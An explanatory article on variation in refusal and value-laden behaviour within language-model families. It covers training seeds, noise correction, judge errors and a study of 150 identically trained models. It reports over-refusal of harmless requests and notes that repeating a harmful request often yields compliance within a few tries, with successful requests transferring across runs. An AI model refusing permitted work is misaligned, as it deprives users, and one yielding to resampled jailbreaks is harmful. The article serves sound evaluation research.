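# How much refusals and value judgments vary within one AI model family

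## Model families, training runs and value-laden behaviour

A large language model is a program that continues a text, such as a question or the start of a document, by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and adding it. The result depends on the model's weights, the numbers (from millions to more than a trillion of them) that training adjusts. Developers usually release models as a family of several sizes under one name, often with a chat version and a reasoning version of each size. Generalising from one member to the whole family is risky when the behaviour involves a value judgment, such as whether to refuse a request. Even two models that a developer trains in the same way on the same data can differ in these judgments while scoring alike on ordinary tests of ability.

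### How a language model is made

A model's weights start as random numbers. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) retrained BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They drew its starting weights from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. A random-number generator draws the weights, and the number that starts the generator is called the seed. A different seed gives different starting weights, and the developer has no reason to prefer one seed over another.

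Pretraining comes next and takes up most of the computing time. The model predicts the next piece of text over a very large corpus, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *data recipe* for a corpus together with the filtering, deduplication and mixing choices behind it. Chance affects pretraining through the order of the documents, which a seed also fixes, and through the hardware. Graphics processors do not always add up numbers in the same order, and the rounding differences grow as training goes on. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining twice from its original seed and got two new models rather than copies of the first. Each *pretraining run*, one execution of pretraining from start to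 finish, is therefore a separate unit, even if it shares a seed with another.

Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved set is a *checkpoint*. Many developers now divide pretraining into parts. Olmo 3 is a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) with public data and code. Its pretraining has a main phase of up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments), a "midtraining" phase of 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, and an extension to long documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Midtraining has its own random order. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that in the older OLMo 2 1B, a seed determines the order of about 12.6 million chunks of text. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ai2 ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results, so what a developer calls one run may have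 had more than one branch. The checkpoint at the end of these phases is the *base model*, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

*Post-training* shapes how a model responds to requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to example requests. In Tülu 3, the open post-training recipe that Chang and colleagues followed, this stage includes the safety examples. Preference optimization then uses pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and a checking program or a second model rewards the good ones.

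Chance also affects these stages. A seed sets the order of the fine-tuning examples, and *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that average scores varied noticeably between seeds at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. At each size, the developers took the run with the best average benchmark score to the next stage. Preference optimization can add randomness through sampling. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes two candidate answers to each request at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random the choice of words is) and a reward model ranks them. Two such runs with different seeds soon learn from different texts, even if they start from identical weights. The same is true of reinforcement learning. Developers' choices also affect the final model. The Olmo team tried four learning rates when fine-tuning its 32B reasoning model, and after the release it continued its best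 reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B.

### Two senses of "family"

A family may be a set of models that share a data recipe and training method and differ only in size or seed. One example is Pythia, a research suite of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (individual weights), all trained on the same collection of English documents. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 training runs with new seeds to the suite.

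A family may also be a set of models that share a product name, which a developer can give to models built in different ways. The simplest difference is the amount of training text. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, on 14 trillion tokens and the smallest, with 1 billion, on 2 trillion. The models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also differ in architecture. Four of the five are dense, meaning they use the whole network for every prediction, while the fifth is a mixture of experts and uses 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time. Only three of the five had audio in their pretraining data. The 12B model, which Google trained from scratch, lacks the separate components that other Gemma 4 models use to process images and sound.

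For refusals, differences in post-training arguably matter more. All sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 share a pretraining corpus of about 36 trillion tokens. But the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that only the flagship models went through the full four-stage post-training, while the smaller ones learned by distillation, i.e. by imitating larger models. Someone who tests the largest Qwen3 is therefore testing a model that learned to refuse in a different way from the small one that may end up on a phone.

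Models that share a name are sometimes also derived from one another. Mistral took its 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1, removed the layers and dimensions that seemed to matter least until 14 billion parameters remained, and trained the result to match the original model's predictions. It then cut that model down to 8 billion parameters, and the 8-billion model down to 3 billion. The three resulting sizes, called Ministral, all descend from one pretraining run, whereas each size of Pythia was pretrained separately. Even so, the Ministral models were not all trained the same way. Ordinary fine-tuning left the 3B reasoning model prone to endless repetition, so the developers trained it to imitate another Mistral model instead. An evaluator can therefore infer little from a shared name unless the developer discloses how each model was made.

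### What counts as value-laden behaviour

Safety tests most often target the refusal of harmful requests. Which requests count as harmful depends on the developer's policy. Google's policy for Gemma 4 lists child sexual abuse material, dangerous content (e.g. instructions for causing real-world harm), sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment, but other developers' policies may differ. Benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT collect requests of this kind. Some prompts wrap the request in a *jailbreak*, text designed to get round the refusal. The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out.

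Refusing harmless requests is the opposite error. For example, a cautious model may decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because of the word "kill". The *over-refusal rate*, which OR-Bench and other benchmarks measure, is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The two rates need to be read together, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests but has an over-refusal rate of 100%.

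Moral and political questions have no answer key. A researcher may ask whether it is acceptable to lie to spare someone's feelings, or whether the state should raise a tax, and record which option the model picks or how strongly it agrees.

A typical test for social stereotypes compares the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a sentence. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that describes Italy as full of "lazy" or "diligent" people. A bias score above 50% means that the model assigned the higher probability to the stereotyped version in more than half of the pairs. This test works on a base model, but a test of refusals does not, because models learn to refuse in post-training. In OLMo 2 1B, stereotype scores rose most sharply within roughly the first 7% of pretraining and changed little overall after that. Stereotypes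 and refusals may therefore vary for different reasons, and a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Averages and profiles

Two models that each comply with 30 of 100 harmful prompts have the same harmful compliance rate, but they may comply with the same 30 prompts or with entirely different ones. If the two models' compliance were statistically independent, we would expect them to share about 9 prompts (30% of 30). An attacker who can try both models succeeds on 30 prompts if the overlap is complete and on 60 if there is none. With no overlap, a developer who fixes one model's 30 failures would fix none of the other's.

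A model's *refusal profile* is the list of its results on each prompt. Each entry is a rate, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time; Chang and colleagues collected 20 responses per prompt from every model. A correlation coefficient can measure how similar two profiles are. In the example, the average refusal rate is always 30%, but the correlation is 1 when the refused prompts overlap completely, 0 when the models share the 9 refusals expected by chance, and about −0.43 when there is no overlap.

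Averages can hide differences between topics as well as between prompts. Yahia and colleagues tested ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters that differ only in their random seed. The models' overall scores on CrowS-Pairs, a stereotype benchmark, varied by up to 3.94 percentage points, but their scores on stereotypes about physical appearance varied by up to 19.44 points. The overall scores do not show this wider range, some of which must be noise because a single topic has fewer test items than the whole benchmark.

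### Underspecification and the MultiBERTs

The concern that equally good models may differ in untested ways predates today's chat assistants. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Such a pipeline is like a system with more unknowns than equations, such as x + y = 10, which has infinitely many solutions. Training is meant to find a model f with a low expected error, R(f), and many different models come close to the minimum. Testing on more data of the same kind only measures R(f) again, so it can't be used to distinguish these models, however differently they behave elsewhere.

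Misleading patterns in training data do not fully explain why models fail, because identically trained models can behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times per task. For one task, scoring how similar two sentences are, they measured how closely each model's treatment of men and women in various occupations followed US employment statistics. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's accuracy on the task was a poor guide to its correlation. On StereoSet, another stereotype benchmark, the five base models spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data. Five runs are a small sample, but the researchers concluded that such results are statements about "individual model checkpoints, and not about architectures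 or learning algorithms."

Sellam and colleagues then publicly released a larger sample, the MultiBERTs. These are 25 pretraining runs of a smaller BERT that differ only in starting weights and data order. On Winogender, which tests whether a system can work out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed near 62.6% across runs. But the correlation between the system's gender preferences and the actual gender make-up of 60 occupations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Part of this spread comes from the small classifier trained on top of each BERT. To check this, the researchers trained five classifiers per run and found that the pretraining seed still contributed a large part of the spread.

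They also proposed a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, which treats both the runs and the test items as samples from a larger population. It repeatedly draws a new set of runs and a new set of items at random from those available, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the result each time. Redrawing both made a large difference in a comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias, where one method appeared better than the other by 0.064. The p-value was 0.005 when only the runs were redrawn and the 60 occupations were held fixed, but 0.132 when both were redrawn. Most researchers would accept only the first as showing a real difference. A study of a single run cannot use this method because it has no other runs to draw from.

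Chang and colleagues point out that neither study included a model that had learned to refuse. BERT fills gaps in sentences and has no way to decline. The studies therefore don't show what happens after safety training. The same safety examples might lead different base models towards the same refusals, or each base model might generalize from them differently.

### Artifact certificates and family certificates

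Sellam and colleagues distinguish the *artifact*, the particular model tested, from the *procedure* that produced it. The same distinction applies to safety assurances, although laws define "a model" differently. An *artifact certificate* is an assurance about one fixed set of weights. Read strictly, a certificate for the original weights of a Gemma 4 model does not cover the compressed copies that Google also publishes, which store each weight with less precision. A *family certificate* is an assurance meant to cover several sizes, runs or versions, based on tests of some of them.

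Artifact and family certificates both require sound measurement, but a family certificate also requires a reason to believe that the untested members behave like the tested ones in the respect it covers. Certifying that no member complies with more than 5% of a set of harmful requests requires average compliance rates to carry over from tested to untested members. Certifying that every member refuses each of 50 named requests about, say, nerve agents is more demanding, because the profile of refusals on individual requests has to carry over too.

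## Separating real differences from measurement noise

Two tests of an unchanged model can give different refusal rates. Before comparing two models in the same family, an evaluator therefore needs to know how much each model's results vary between repeated tests.

### Sampling the same model again

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next word fragment. At higher temperatures it picks partly at random, so it may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this happens. Four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A sampling seed fixes the random draws made while a model answers, and is unrelated to the seeds used in training.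 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. On average, 24.9% of requests received more than one label across a model's 20 responses.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
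| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The share of flips depends on the model, the number of responses, and how the responses are labeled. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one compliance is 23% in five responses and 64% in 20. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of flips fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Flips also vary by topic. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Models' responses seem to vary most when it is unclear whether the request is harmful.

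A model is not fully repeatable even at temperature zero. The rounding differences that affect training also arise here, because the order of additions depends on which requests a server processes together. One such difference can change which fragment is most probable, and the rest of the answer then diverges. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73.4% of Larsen's requests and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), between 12% and 58% of responses repeated exactly from run to run, while the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average, so an average refusal rate is more repeatable than a profile. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which concerns success at longer tasks rather than refusals, reports that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variance between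 runs and sometimes increased it.

Temperature's effect on the average is less clear than its effect on flips. In Larsen's study, compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, perhaps because the answers became less coherent. But *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that safety failures rose steadily with temperature.

An attacker can exploit these flips by repeating a request. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request (about 13% of the total) with at least one compliant response in 20. For half of these combinations, the attacker would need two attempts or fewer on average to get a compliant response.

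### How large the noise is

If a model refuses with probability p, the refusal rate over n independent responses has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For one prompt with a true refusal rate of 50% and 20 responses, the standard error is √(0.25/20) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points, so an evaluator could easily record 40% in one test and 60% in the next. With one response to each of 440 prompts and an average refusal rate of 75%, the standard error is √(0.1875/440) = 0.021, or about 2 points. A test can therefore estimate a model's average refusal rate much more precisely than its rate on any single prompt.

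The measured difference between two models includes the noise in both measurements. With 440 separate prompts for each model, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.1 = 2.9 points, so a gap must be at least about 5.7 points to be significant at the 5% level. Giving both models the same prompts reduces this error, because the models often refuse the same ones. If their responses correlate at 0.5 across prompts, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the threshold to about 4.

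Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two parts of this noise:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging several responses per question reduces it. Data variance comes from using one set of questions rather than another equally good set, and only adding questions reduces its effect on the average. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if their scores are treated as coming from separate tests. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

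The kind of variance that matters depends on the claim. Data variance is irrelevant to a certificate that a model refuses 50 named requests, because the certificate covers only those requests. A certificate about harmful requests in general has to allow for both kinds of variance.

### The choice of prompts

The formula for data variance assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests of interest, which benchmark prompts rarely are. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from ten public benchmarks to six commercial models. The models refused few prompts from the classic over-refusal benchmarks, so a low over-refusal rate may reflect easy prompts. Jordan also separately logged the requests that a provider's filter had blocked. Without that step, an evaluator may attribute the filter's refusals to the model's weights.

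Small changes in wording can matter as much. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) examines requests for recommendations of local businesses and professionals. Requests about doctors were refused 31% of the time overall. One wording that asked for a list was never refused, while wordings that asked for advice or for someone to trust were refused 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models more often refused to rate offensive texts when the prompt did not insist on an answer. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time under that condition. The same change made little difference on a task that asked whether one sentence follows from another.

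Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, reworded 2,000 harmless prompts to make a set of about 10,000. They compared each prompt a model refused with the most similar prompts it had accepted, and gave the refusal a "confusion" score based on how differently the model processed them. Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.6% to 4.9% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral 7B's refusals had a high confusion score, compared with 21% for Mistral Nemo and 0.4% for Qwen 3 8B. The scores are hard to interpret on their own, partly because some rewordings may have changed the meaning of the prompt. The researchers accepted rewordings with a similarity to the original as low as 0.60, where 1 is identical.

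### Errors of the automated judge

Nobody reads 70,000 responses by hand, so most studies use a second language model, the *judge*, to label them. Its errors do not average out. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for the rate that a judge reports. Applied to compliance, it is:

reported rate = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Here θ is the true compliance rate, q₁ (sensitivity) is the share of compliant responses the judge labels correctly, and q₀ (specificity) is the share of refusals it labels correctly. If a model complies with 10% of requests, and the judge correctly labels 95% of compliant responses and 90% of refusals, the reported rate is 0.095 + 0.09 = 0.185, or 18.5%, nearly twice the true rate. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

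An evaluator can correct this by having people label some of the responses, estimating q₀ and q₁ from those labels, and solving the formula for θ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals that account for uncertainty from both the human-labelled sample and the test. The correction becomes unstable when the judge does little better than chance, because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is then close to zero.

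*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on another's, which can distort comparisons between models. For example, a second model might also comply with 10% of requests but phrase its refusals more plainly, so that the judge classifies 95% of them correctly. Its reported rate would be 14%, making it look 4.5 points safer than the first model. Correcting both models with the values from the first would widen the gap to 5.3 points, with the first at 10% and the second at 4.7%. Fiedler found a real case of this kind on biology exam questions, where a shared correction made the better of two models look worse, with apparent confidence. Estimating the judge's errors separately for each model fixes this but requires more human labelling.

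High agreement between judges is limited evidence that their labels are reliable. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that judges agree often because most responses deserve the same label. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the models, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses. But both judges labelled most responses as refusals, so they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. The compliance rate on these responses was 5.6% by one judge's labels and 8.3% by the other's.

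Judges can disagree on individual labels without changing the average much. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three other judges agreed with the main judge on only 85% to 91% of compliance labels, yet replacing the main judge changed a defended model's measured compliance rate by at most 0.65 percentage points. That rate was only 2% to 3%, however, so the change could still be a sizeable fraction of it.

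Judges are also inconsistent. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a judge labelled the same 200 responses twice at temperature zero and gave the same verdict on stereotyping for 94% of them. Larsen examined requests for which a model produced the same text five times at temperature zero. The judge still gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such requests with Qwen 2.5, but for only 1 of 643 with Llama. Some of the flips at temperature zero are therefore judge errors, and their rate varies by model.

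### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise makes two refusal profiles look less alike than they are. Even the profiles of two copies of one model would not correlate at 1 if each entry were based on 20 randomly sampled responses. Charles Spearman's 1904 correction estimates what the correlation would be without this noise. Chang and colleagues use it to compare pretraining runs.

The evaluator first splits each model's responses to every prompt into two halves, for example the odd-numbered and the even-numbered ones, and correlates the two resulting profiles. Suppose the result is 0.82. Each half contains only 10 of the 20 responses and is noisier than the full set, so the Spearman–Brown formula scales the figure up: 2 × 0.82/(1 + 0.82) = 0.90. This is the model's *reliability*, the correlation to expect between two complete tests of the same model. The evaluator then divides the observed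 correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

If two profiles have an observed correlation of 0.75 and each has a reliability of 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.75/0.90 = 0.83. Noise explains part of the gap between 0.75 and 1, but the remaining 0.17 suggests a real difference between the profiles.

The correction works badly when reliability is low. If both reliabilities had been 0.70, the corrected correlation would have been 1.07, above the maximum possible value of 1. In a simulation modelled on psychological tests, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports corrected correlations from 0.38 to 1.72 when the true correlation was 0.80. Collecting more responses per prompt is better than relying on a larger correction.

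Errors that two models share are a more serious problem. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* explains that Spearman's formula is correct only if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Two models trained from the same base model may write almost the same refusal to a prompt, and the judge may mistake both for compliance. This mistake raises the correlation between the models. It also recurs in both halves of each model's responses, so the reliability estimate counts it as a real feature of the model and the correction does not remove it. Human labels on a sample of such pairs can show how much of the similarity comes from the judge.

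The correction also removes only the noise that differs between the two halves. If all responses are to the same wording of each prompt, reliability doesn't measure how the profile would change under another wording. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in level. If one model's refusal rate is exactly 10 points higher than another's on every prompt, their correlation is 1.

### Dividing the variance between stages of training

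Once an evaluator has allowed for noise, the remaining differences can come from several stages of training. A *nested* variance model assigns a share to each. Several pretraining runs belong to each data recipe, several post-training seeds to each run, and many sampled responses to each finished model. The model's measured refusal rate is a sum:

y = μ + R + P + S + e

μ is the average over all models, R the shift due to the data recipe, P the further shift due to the pretraining run within that recipe, S the shift due to the post-training seed within that run, and e the sampling error. If these shifts are independent, their variances add up:

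Var(y) = σ²_R + σ²_P + σ²_S + σ²_e/n

where n is the number of responses per model. Only the last term shrinks as n grows. Suppose that pretraining runs of one recipe typically differ from their average by 3 points and post-training seeds by 2, and that sampling adds an error of 1 point. A single model then estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of √(9 + 4 + 1) = 3.7 points. Four times as many responses would reduce this only to 3.6, whereas testing one model from each of three pretraining runs would reduce it to 2.2.

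An evaluator can estimate a term only by varying it. Larsen's study estimates only the sampling term, because it tests one fixed set of weights per model. Chang and colleagues report that Fraser and colleagues (2025) varied the fine-tuning seed and found that it changes how harmful a model is overall. Separating P from R requires at least two pretraining runs of the same recipe. Most commercial families offer just one run per size, so a difference between the 8B and 70B models may come from size, chance in pretraining, or both.

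The same reasoning applies to profiles if every term can take a different value for each prompt. The model then needs one more term, D, for how readily models in general refuse that prompt. Two models correlate to the extent that they share terms:

- A *cross-recipe pair*, with different data recipes and pretraining runs, shares only D.
- A *same-recipe pair*, whose base models come from different pretraining runs on one recipe, shares D and R.
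- A *same-base pair*, two models post-trained from one base model with different seeds, shares D, R and P.

If D accounts for 70% of the variance that remains after removing sampling noise, R for 5%, P for 15% and S for 10%, the three corrected correlations are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90. The difference of 0.15 between same-recipe pairs (0.75) and same-base pairs (0.90) is P, the pretraining run's share. These shares depend on the prompts. Adding many requests that every model refuses and many that every model answers would increase D and push all three correlations towards 1 without any change in the models.

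### Wording and context in value questions

Value judgments are also hard to measure because a model's answer often depends on the task in which the question comes up. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of options in five contexts: with no stated task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. The researchers tested every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found that the model's choices differed in 37% of cases.

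On Llama 3.3 70B, where they also ran controls, the figure was 37% for context, 10% for paraphrases and 5% for temperature. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the significance level they used, so temperature had no visible effect. The paraphrase figure comes from only 3 of 30 comparisons, too few to distinguish confidently from chance. Context had a much larger effect than either. Every model leaned more towards poorer countries than it did on average when writing a video script, and more towards richer ones when it had no stated task, so a test without a context is not a neutral baseline.

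In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money and events affecting the AI itself. The overall order was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between them. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and none in the other contexts.

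Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this difference must be noise, because the largest of five imprecise estimates would exceed the smallest even if the true rate were the same in every context. The experiment cannot show whether the model's own preferences change or whether it writes what a Reddit user or a pupil would be likely to say, though this distinction matters little for predicting its output.

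The format of a question can change the answer too. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) tested models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families on 1,079 moral dilemmas written with the help of GPT-4o. Each dilemma came with up to six possible actions, each expressing one moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. In some questions the models accepted or rejected a single action, and in others they chose among two, three or all six. The researchers drew paraphrases at random and shuffled the options, so the inconsistencies they report are between these formats rather than between paraphrases.

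When choosing among all six options, every model favoured care and fairness and rarely picked loyalty or sanctity. GPT-4o seldom chose the sanctity option from the list but agreed with it comparatively often when shown it alone. These answers can be consistent, since a person can approve of one action and still prefer another. Llama 3 70B often chose authority from the list but rejected it when shown it alone, which is harder to reconcile unless the model saw it as the least bad option. GPT-4o was the most consistent model across formats, but it had also written and graded the dilemmas.

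In the variance model, wording, format and context each add a term, and the part that differs between models distorts comparisons. For example, two models of different sizes from one family may rank the same outcomes differently in a school essay but alike in a news article. Even if both models are asked a question in the same words, the result may hold only for those words, so an evaluator has to ask both models the question in several wordings and contexts and check whether the difference persists.

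## Repeating pretraining on the same data

To find out how much of a model's behaviour comes from chance in pretraining, researchers have to pretrain several models on the same data and compare them. Few such sets exist because pretraining is expensive. Before their own study, Chang and colleagues knew of none in which the models had also learned to refuse.

### Ability scores across runs

Scores on tests of ability change little from one run to the next. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The standard deviation between runs exceeded 1 point on only two of 13 benchmarks, HumanEval (1.11 points, 164 problems) and COPA (2.15 points, 100 questions). Both are much smaller than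 HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions and had a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

On a small test, a model's score depends more on the choice of questions than on the choice of pretraining run. With only 100 questions, one model's COPA score has a standard error of about 4 points, twice the standard deviation between runs. A longer test would therefore help an evaluator compare ability scores more than a second pretraining run would.

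The PolyPythias runs show similar stability at smaller sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Two of the 50 runs had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, and they were also the only runs in which the training loss (a measure of prediction error) suddenly jumped. Statistics of their weights, such as average size and spread, became abnormal long before accuracy fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably from these statistics, so they could not have used them to stop a bad run early.

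Runs with similar scores still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often runs of the same model size chose the same answer on two sets of school science questions. Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement. Refusals follow the same pattern, with similar average rates but differences in what is refused.

### Refusals in 150 models

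Chang and colleagues asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model that refuses the same requests. They took most of their base models from DataDecide, Ai2's suite of models for comparing pretraining corpora. DataDecide includes three pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model for each of 25 data recipes, with 100 billion tokens per run. The recipes start from public collections such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb. In each run, one seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data.

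Every base model then went through the first two stages of Tülu 3 post-training, which are fine-tuning on about 866,000 example conversations and preference optimization on about 378,000 pairs of answers. The researchers left out reinforcement learning, which adds no safety data in this procedure. They post-trained each base model twice, changing only the order of the examples. With 25 recipes and three pretraining runs per recipe, this gave 150 models.

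Each model responded 20 times, at a temperature of 1, to each of 3,212 harmful requests in adversarial wording. The requests came from public benchmarks, and the researchers had removed those that overlapped with the post-training data. WildGuard, an open moderation model, labelled each response as a refusal or not. After discarding incoherent responses, the researchers calculated how often each model complied with each request. They then correlated these compliance rates between every pair of models and corrected for sampling noise.

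| Kind of pair | Pairs | Mean corrected correlation (95% interval) | Range of single pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-base | 75 | 0.984 (0.982–0.985) | 0.966–0.994 |
| Same-recipe | 300 | 0.811 (0.804–0.817) | 0.716–0.857 |
| Cross-recipe | 10,800 | 0.779 (0.766–0.788) | 0.456–0.863 |

Two models built on the same base model have almost the same refusal profile. When their base models come from separate pretraining runs on the same data (same-recipe pairs), the average correlation between their profiles is 0.173 lower. When the recipes also differ (cross-recipe pairs), it falls by only another 0.032. Every same-base pair was more alike than any same-recipe pair, while the correlations for same-recipe and cross-recipe pairs overlap widely. The three averages ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes, and the drop from same-base to same-recipe pairs was always between 0.145 and 0.209.

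We can use these correlations to estimate the terms in the variance model of profiles. The tendency of all models to refuse some requests more than others accounts for 0.779 of the variance, the recipe for 0.032, the pretraining run for 0.173 and the post-training seed for 0.016. If we leave out this shared tendency, the pretraining run accounts for about 78% of the remaining variance, the recipe for 14% and the post-training seed for 7%.

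The effect of data was small except for one recipe, which keeps only the 3% of documents in a large web corpus that a classifier rated most educational. Its models correlated at 0.794 with each other but at only 0.647 on average with models from other recipes. Filtering this heavily can evidently change which requests a model refuses. Most of the other recipes were more alike, and the average of 0.032 would probably have been larger with a more varied set of recipes.

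Two runs with a correlation of 0.811 still have much in common. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of requests that one model complied with most often and checked how often a second model complied with them. They chose these requests using half of the first model's responses and measured its compliance rate on the other half, so that chance would not inflate the rate. A same-base partner complied 99.4% as often as the first model, a same-recipe partner 93.1% and a cross-recipe partner 91.9%. If testers find the requests that most reliably get past one model's refusals, most of those requests will also work on a model from another run.

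The overlap is smaller under a strict threshold for single requests. When one model complied with a request at least nine times in ten, its same-base partner also did so in 75.0% of cases, a same-recipe partner in 60.9% and a cross-recipe partner in 58.7%. Even the same-base figure is well below 100%, partly because a model with a true compliance rate near 90% can easily fall on either side of the threshold in 20 responses. A developer who assumed that a second run shared all these weaknesses would be wrong about roughly four in ten.

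The remaining differences are consistent enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference and matched the other 75 models to the references by their refusal profiles. All 75 matches were correct. With 50 randomly chosen requests instead of the full set, 98% were correct on average. Matching models from an unseen run to their data recipe succeeded for only 24 of 50 models, compared with 2 expected by chance. The researchers showed this only for models with the same post-training procedure, so it may not work on a model fine-tuned for another purpose.

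### Why averages behave differently from profiles

The data recipe appears to matter most for how often a model complies overall. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in average compliance rates to the recipe (95% interval 12% to 70%), 32% to differences between pretraining runs on the same recipe (16% to 59%) and 19% to the post-training seed (11% to 37%). The intervals overlap, so the data do not establish that the recipe matters more than the pretraining run.

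This result is compatible with the recipe's small effect on profiles because uniform differences in level don't change a correlation. If one recipe makes its models comply 3 points more often with every request, their average compliance rises by 3 points, but their correlation with other models stays the same.

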